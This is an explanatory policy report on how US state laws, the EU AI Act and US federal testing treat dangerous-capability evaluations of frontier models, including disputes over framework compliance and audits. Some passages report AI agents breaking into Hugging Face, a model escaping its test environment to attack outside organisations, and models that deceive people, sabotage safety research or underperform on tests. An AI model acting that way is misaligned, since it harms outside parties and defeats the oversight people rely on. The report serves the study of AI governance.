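Birch could still face legal action over its public statements. If it announced that its model "cannot carry out cyberattacks", the attorney general could argue that the statement was materially misleading, because the model had succeeded four times. The laws excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A narrower claim, that the model hadn't passed Birch's threshold, would be much easier to defend.

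This arrangement rewards vague promises. Alder takes on legal risk by naming a test and a score, while Birch's wording leaves it room to argue, so a company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to copy Birch. Public criticism encourages clearer promises, since anyone can compare the two frameworks, but the statutes don't require Birch to adopt a clearer threshold.

Alder could also loosen its rule, for example by raising the threshold from three successes to five. New York and Illinois would require it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen a standard eight days before a release, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and explain the change three weeks after the release.

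### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over the wording of a framework arose five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. This was another precautionary classification, as OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold.

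OpenAI did apply safeguards against people who might misuse the model, but the complaint concerned a different kind of safeguard. Fortune (2026) quoted the company's list of misuse safeguards, which included safety training, automated monitoring and trusted access for advanced capabilities.

OpenAI's framework calls for special protections when a model has High hacking ability, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These protections are meant to prevent the model from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

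OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. It said the extra protections were necessary only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card.

OpenAI also argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company relied on proxy evaluations, which measure something related to autonomy, and on the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

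Critics rejected both arguments. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies beyond following a plan they choose themselves.

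The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety. It wouldn't comment on any investigation, or confirm or deny that one existed.

OpenAI needed the protections regardless of the model's autonomy if the Midas Project's reading is correct. If OpenAI's reading is correct, whether it needed them depends on how sure it had to be that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking ability without definitive evidence of it, but concluded, also without a definitive test, that the model didn't have enough autonomy to matter. These decisions could be consistent if the autonomy results were much clearer than the hacking results, but the autonomy results came from proxies.

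The state laws contain no rule for choosing between two readings of a framework. The good-faith exception in New York's text, which closely follows California's, protects statements about compliance but not the failure to comply. If a court applied SB 53 in the same way, OpenAI's sincere belief in its reading might defeat a charge of misleading the public, but the court could still find that the company broke its framework. The court would also have to decide whether a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour through a system card published with the model. If so, a company could adjust its promises to suit each new model at release.

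A similar dispute followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July 2026, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to have met the Critical threshold for hacking. Johnston agreed, based on "a plain reading" of the framework. The critics argued that OpenAI's own rules might have required it to stop work. OpenAI later found Critical ability in a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

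### Who checks compliance

The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both its framework and the system card. Outsiders can compare such documents, but they can't see tests a company skipped or results it left out. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires them to describe and justify the redactions where possible and to keep the full text for five years.

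Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so officials must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, but the state can't count on them to come forward, even though they may be the only people who know that a company ignored a bad result.

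*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026 by 13 writers led by Scott Singer, gives a more favourable assessment. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules. Companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims.

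Both assessments can be right, because California can sue a company that breaks its promises but has few routine ways to detect a breach. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and assess companies, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

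The level of detail matters most for test results. If California expected frameworks to name their tests and the results that trigger safeguards, as Alder's does, officials could prove a violation from a company's records. But a company might then have to keep using a test that no longer suited its models until it revised the framework.

Independent expertise is also scarce. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, a member of its advisory group had moved to OpenAI, and another writer had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports under SB 53. These moves show how often the people who check AI companies and the people who work for them come from the same small group, though they don't discredit the report, which lists them.

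California has begun to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors that won't start until 2029. Moses points out that neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. Under SB 813, if someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a voluntary audit is relevant to the company's liability but doesn't settle it.

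Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. Johnson (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. He identified conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing a general-purpose technology as unsolved problems.

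OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but argued in August 2026 that the law should go further. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Both motives are plausible. Stricter checks would make it harder for any company, including OpenAI, to be the only judge of whether it had kept its promises.

### What an Illinois audit can check

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework.

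The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the findings. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to avoid harsh conclusions.

The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The Illinois General Assembly didn't explicitly give auditors access to the model itself. An auditor could argue that the model counts as necessary material. Without access to it, the auditor might have to judge an evaluation from the company's records without repeating it.

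At Alder, an auditor could examine the test logs, confirm that the model succeeded four times, and check whether the outside jailbreak test took place before release. The auditor could also look for failed or abandoned tests missing from the system card. At Birch, the auditor could check that someone compared the result with the threshold and recorded the reasons. The audit doesn't cover whether Birch should have chosen a stricter threshold, so Birch could pass by carefully following a weak framework.

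An audit would also have helped with the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The auditor would have seen the full autonomy results and any internal discussion of what the framework meant. The law requires a signed report on whether the company has "substantially complied", with an explanation of any material deviation. The auditor would therefore have had to take a position on the disputed wording, although a court could still have disagreed.

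The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Most companies scored poorly on governance in SaferAI's grading, so auditors may have many improvements to recommend.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. When officials ask for access to the report, the company may still make the redactions the law permits. An official who suspects a redaction hides a violation may therefore need to go to court to see the evidence.

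By the time a yearly audit reveals that a company released a model without the promised safeguards, customers may have used the model for months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks apart, so one audit might have to cover several generations of models. The auditor can recommend changes but can't block a release, and only the attorney general can seek a penalty.

A California bill, the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, December 2026). An auditor inside the company could see a test result before release and challenge a doubtful reading of the framework while the company still had time to add safeguards.

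## When can the European Commission act on an evaluation?

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has much stronger powers over AI developers than the three US states have. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand a company's test results, test a model itself, order safeguards and restrict a model's sale in Europe. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work.

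The AI Act sets a separate legal test for each step the Commission can take, and none of these tests is defined by an evaluation score. A worrying result can justify an investigation or an order to add safeguards, but the Commission can't fine a company unless the company has also broken one of its duties.

| Step | Legal test | What the Commission decides |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the model (Articles 51 and 52) | Training used more than 10^25 operations, or the model has equivalent capabilities or impact | Whether to accept a company's objection, and whether to add smaller models |
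| Receive an alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk | Whether to act on the alert |
| Request documents (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance | Whom to ask, what for and by when |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The documents were insufficient, or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk | Who tests, and with what access |
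| Order safeguards (Article 93) | An evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Which safeguards to require |
| Restrict or withdraw the model (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | How far to go |
| Fine the company (Article 101) | The company broke its duties intentionally or negligently | Whether to fine, and how much |

### Which models the rules cover

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law's definition of systemic risk, quoted on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, covers risks that come specifically from the most capable models and can spread at scale. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Unlike the US state laws, the definition doesn't specify a number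 of casualties, so the Commission has more room to decide what counts.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with appropriate technical tools such as benchmarks, but the article doesn't specify a benchmark or a score. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the compute threshold in the state laws. The Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes.

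Article 52 gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after the company learns that it will. Suppose a developer starts a 12-week training run on March 1 that will use 3 × 10^25 operations at a steady rate. The model crosses the threshold after four weeks, but the developer knows on March 1 that it will. The developer must notify the Commission by about March 15, before there is a finished model to test.

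This timing makes the presumption hard to contest. A company can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it makes that argument with the notification. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects the argument to be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Early in training, a company could offer only forecasts or results from smaller models.

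The company also has the burden of proof. The Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated", and the act doesn't say how much evidence would be enough. A series of tests in which the model failed to carry out cyberattacks would probably not be enough, because the company would also have to address every other systemic risk.

Evaluations can have more influence on how smaller models are regulated. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. A strong result on a dangerous task could therefore bring such a model under the rules. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but must give new reasons.

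### The duty to test

The developer of a model in this category must evaluate it using standard protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The developer must also try to break the model's protections, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

The Commission can use the phrase "state of the art" to challenge weak testing. If leading evaluators give a model 50 million tokens for a hacking task and a developer stops at 2.5 million, officials could argue that the low score doesn't satisfy the duty. The developer could reply that experts haven't agreed on a standard budget. Under the act, the Commission and, eventually, the courts would settle that dispute.

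These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The EU left them unchanged when it simplified parts of the act in summer 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). The European Commission says models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### How the Code of Practice turns a result into a decision

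Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risk but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, describes how a company should set one.

A company that signs the chapter sets risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. For these four, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one tier must be one the model hasn't reached. The company explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

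It then adds a safety margin in case testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, the model is later improved, or people get around its safeguards.

Heron, the invented model, took over a simulated network in four of ten attempts. Suppose its developer considers the risk unacceptable without extra safeguards once a model succeeds in half its attempts. The developer suspects that criminals would do better than its testers, so it sets a margin of 20 percentage points and acts at 30%. Heron's 40% is below the 50% tier but inside the margin, so the developer can't release it until it has added safeguards and reassessed the risk. With a five-point margin, the same result would have been acceptable.

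The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. Signatories may find it as hard to calculate as Anthropic did under its earlier policy, but they have to justify the margin they choose.

A company commits that if it finds a risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk. This is stricter than the conditional promises in Anthropic's current policy, but the company still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

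The company records its reasoning in a model report and sends it to the AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. The report must justify the decision to go ahead, including the safety margin, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Public system cards often omit this information, but the AI Office can use the report to see which later results should make the company reconsider its decision.

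The Code makes it harder than the state laws do for a company to benefit from a vague threshold. Birch, the invented company whose threshold referred to "well-defended organisations", would have to turn that phrase into something measurable, though it could still choose an undemanding measure. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code requires companies to justify their criteria but leaves them discretion over what counts as an adequate justification, and proposes a public taxonomy of these choices.

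### What signing changes

A developer has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the Code. Signing gives it an agreed way to show compliance and, according to a Commission release reprinted by EU Reporter (2025), "reduced burden and increased legal certainty". When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account the commitments the developer made under the Code.

Under *Article 55*, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". It can design its own method but must persuade the Commission that the method is good enough. The Commission has no agreed set of documents to start from, so it may need to ask such a company for more information.

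The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first, in summer 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went further than the act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The first list of signatories included none of the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, although the act applies to them if they offer their models in the EU.

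### From suspicion to a Commission test

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. In June 2026 it appointed 60 independent experts to this panel (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category.

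The panel needs only "reason to suspect" a risk to send the Commission an alert, which is a low standard. A single success in a government test, such as Kimi K3's takeover of a simulated network, might be enough if the panel could explain how it pointed to a concrete risk in Europe. The panel doesn't have to show that the company broke a rule. The Commission can still decide not to act on the alert.

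Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents without suspecting a breach. It can ask for the records that companies must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For an evaluation, this could include logs of failed attempts, elicitation methods and earlier versions of a result. Incomplete or misleading answers can themselves lead to a fine.

Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself, either to check compliance when the documents it requested were insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. To investigate systemic risks, it doesn't need to have requested documents first. Before any evaluation, the Commission must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can use its own staff or appoint independent experts.

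In July 2026, the Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on. It can also ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation.

This access goes well beyond what outside testers usually get. With the weights, the Commission's experts could search a model's internal workings for hidden abilities, or retrain it to check whether it had performed below its ability in tests.

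The Commission can also make a company switch off logging of the testers' activity. The company then can't learn the test questions and train its next model on them. But it also can't easily check whether the testers made a mistake, so it may have more reason to dispute a bad result later.

When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider whether that person had a contract with any developer during the previous 12 months, but it doesn't have to exclude everyone who did. A strict ban might leave too few qualified people. Companies can object to an appointment, but the Commission decides.

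The Commission's practical capacity is more limited than its legal power. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit responsible for the most capable models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller.

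### Orders, restrictions and fines

An evaluation has its most direct legal effect under Article 93. If the Commission's own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. The concern must be both serious and backed by evidence, so a speculative argument that catastrophe is likely might not be enough. But the Commission doesn't have to prove that harm will probably occur, and a well-documented 10% chance of a catastrophe might satisfy the test.

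The Commission's power to order safeguards depends on an evaluation under Article 92. A company's system card, a UK AISI report or a paper by university researchers can lead the Commission to investigate, but it can't order safeguards on that basis alone.

Article 93 also lets the Commission restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it when this is "necessary and appropriate". The wording doesn't require a prior evaluation. Taken literally, this means the Commission would need less evidence to remove a model than to order a new filter. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires a severe measure to be proportionate to its aim. In practice, the Commission would want an evaluation before taking either step.

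Another gap is that the article lets the Commission order a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and EU representatives, but doesn't mention the duty to test in Article 55. If a company tested poorly but no Commission evaluation had raised serious concern, a fine would be the clearest remedy.

In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning the company appears to have broken the law. Even if a model has a dangerous capability, officials would still have to identify an apparent breach, such as a failure to add safeguards that the company had found necessary.

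A company might challenge this power in court. The regulation is based on provisions in Articles 92 and 101 that let the Commission set detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, but neither article mentions interim measures.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company broke its duties intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, compared with at most $3 million per violation under the New York and Illinois laws.

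The company can see the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission decides, and has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can also appeal a fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years to act after the conduct ends, and that period restarts whenever it takes an investigative step such as requesting information.

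Many cases may end without a fine. The Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice". If a company under scrutiny offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and end the matter. This could be much faster than a contested fine, but the public might learn less about the evidence.

### The first inquiries

In August 2026, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia for information about their safety, security and training practices. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the act. Lawfare had earlier raised the question of whether the AI Office would use Article 91 routinely or only in exceptional cases. Sending so many requests within a month suggests routine use.

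The AI Office then inquired into two incidents from that summer. One was the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiries on October 14. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

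The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests to AI developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the AI Office wanted to know whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

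On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations.

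Opening proceedings would mean that officials were considering a fine, not that the Commission had found a violation. They would still have to identify which duty each company had broken. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

Lawyers have questioned whether the act applies to these incidents, since both happened during testing. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, but that exclusion is harder to claim for a model that a company plans to sell.

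The definition of a general-purpose model also helps the companies because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page shows. On this reading, Article 55 doesn't yet cover an unreleased model in a hacking test.

The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", and that this word would seem to add very little if nothing before release counted. The companies could reply that the word still covers the training and changes that developers continue after release. Their reply is plausible, but it would mean the rules barely cover the period when a developer first discovers what a new model can do.

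Another argument is that the exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents entered real computer systems. But the companies had meant to test them in simulated environments, and the act defines real-world testing as a planned way to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation. A court might therefore not apply the term to an accidental escape.

Whether each model was already on the market may matter more, because Article 2(8) exempts activity only before that point. A company testing a model that customers could already use would find the exemption much harder to invoke, even if its staff considered the work research.

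The hardest cases involve unreleased models that employees already use for ordinary work. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. He examines arguments on both sides about how far the act covers internal use and considers the question open.

One argument for including an unreleased model comes from Recital 97, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A powerful unreleased model that writes code for its developer might therefore be covered.

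This argument has limits. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself. Under the act, a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if the use is in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic could say that their internal use is mainly in the United States. A model undergoing a hacking test also isn't necessarily doing the company's ordinary work.

The companies probably have the better reading of the text if the model existed only as a research prototype. The Commission has a stronger case if the model was already on sale, or if it can show that weaknesses in the company's risk assessment also affected released models. It could then act on what the incident revealed about the company's wider practices, without treating the test itself as the violation.

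A policy argument for the exemption is that companies may run fewer dangerous-capability tests if they risk fines whenever one goes wrong. The argument against it is that a company that connects a hacking agent to the internet by mistake puts other people at risk, whether or not the model is for sale. Under Article 2(8), exempt research must still comply with other EU law, so the exemption wouldn't make a break-in lawful.

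### Evaluators inside the companies

A formal evaluation under Article 92 may begin only after a company has made its decision. The AI Office is exploring a way to put outsiders closer to that decision. Its *Call for participants*, published on November 27, 2026, announced an online workshop for January 2027 on "embedded evaluations". In these evaluations, qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period.

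Embedded evaluators could see much that an ordinary tester misses, such as a company dropping a test after a bad result. They could also ask researchers why they chose a certain token budget, and examine models that the company never releases.

Long access can also make evaluators less independent. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share the staff's assumptions or hope to be hired. The AI Office asks whether evaluators should rotate and whether they should have to wait before taking a job with the company. It also asks who should grade evaluators, what they could publish, on what grounds a company could delay publication, and whether evaluators should state in their reports if redactions affect the conclusions, as METR did in its pilot report.

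The workshop doesn't create a duty to accept embedded evaluators. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, which would give officials a permanent presence there. In September 2026, Amodei voluntarily committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators desks, badges, laptops and permissions close to those of its internal risk staff, and to letting the evaluators publish what they find.

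A company can end or narrow access that it grants voluntarily. The Commission could already demand employee-level access under the implementing regulation, but only for an evaluation with a stated legal basis and purpose. It might get a longer arrangement through Article 93. If OpenAI or Anthropic offered to host evaluators to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission could make that offer binding, and the company could then face a fine for shutting them out.

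## How does the US federal government select models for review before release?

The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements with companies to get models for testing, and has no law like the EU's AI Act that lets it demand them. Since June 2026, an executive order has also invited companies to submit models with advanced hacking ability. The threshold for "advanced" is classified. Officials asked OpenAI to restrict one model, GPT-5.6, before they had finished writing the rules.

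### What CAISI can test

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI has also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

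CAISI's agreements with AI developers let it evaluate their models before and after release and do related research with them. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and testing can happen in classified settings.

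NIST's announcement doesn't mention a capability threshold, so which models CAISI tests seems to depend on what each company offers. The announcement describes any product changes that result from testing as voluntary. CAISI can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but the agreements, as NIST describes them, don't let CAISI delay a release.

The government has been inconsistent about how much of this to make public. The Commerce Department removed its announcement of the three new agreements from its website within a week. Rozen found no explanation for the removal (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026).

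### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models, and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones. If a developer uses every part of the framework, the process has four steps:

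1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model more widely.

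The order doesn't specify how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. It leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. The phrase follows a clause about setting the threshold, so on a narrow reading the director sets the threshold and other officials could apply it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reads it as also covering the designation of individual models. The difference would matter for a model with borderline results. The hypothetical model Heron, for example, took over a simulated network in four of ten attempts, but two of those successes were doubtful, and someone would have to decide whether to count them.

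Only hacking ability counts toward the designation. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside Section 3, although CAISI could still test it under its agreements.

The order's text puts the 30-day review before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. For example, a developer planning to give partners a model on October 1 could give the government access on September 1. If the partners then had the model for six weeks before its public release, the public would get it in mid-November, about 75 days after the review began. The order doesn't limit the time between the partner and public releases. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days for government access.

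The order also doesn't attach a consequence to a bad result. If the NSA found that a model could break into almost any network, Section 3 would not require the developer to add safeguards or delay release. The section states that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Two general provisions near the end of the order weaken the protection this offers companies. One preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The other says that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose review lasted 60 days couldn't sue to enforce the order's 30-day limit.

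The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if its developer declines to take part, the definition of which models to review is too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

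A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, and some people in the administration thought the order assigned a new group to work CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to continue testing and to share its results within the government.

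CAISI and UK AISI's joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still came out after the pause began, but the pause removed a regular source of public evidence just as federal testing began to affect releases. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He supported a role for the NSA and wanted it to work with CAISI.

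### GPT-5.6

The first test of the new approach came in late June, about five weeks before the framework was due. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The day before the request became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

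An unnamed source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Anthropic had warned in the spring that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws. Officials wanted to be sure companies releasing comparable models had adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's published results partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the company's Critical threshold for hacking.

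Both conclusions can be right. According to Axios' source, the government was concerned that GPT-5.6 resembled another worrying model, while OpenAI's threshold is whether a model can carry out attacks from start to finish. A model can match Mythos Preview on a benchmark and still fall short of OpenAI's threshold. But "Mythos-like" is only a comparison, so another developer couldn't tell from it how close a model has to come to cause concern.

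On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 customers it didn't name, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Accounts of how officials vetted these customers differ in emphasis. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In its public statement, OpenAI said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI supplied names, the government gave feedback, and customers needed government clearance to get access.

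OpenAI complied but said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend networks. It accepted the arrangement because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. The company also defended a phased release on safety grounds, saying that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch, so that uncertainty alone hadn't persuaded the company to restrict access so tightly.

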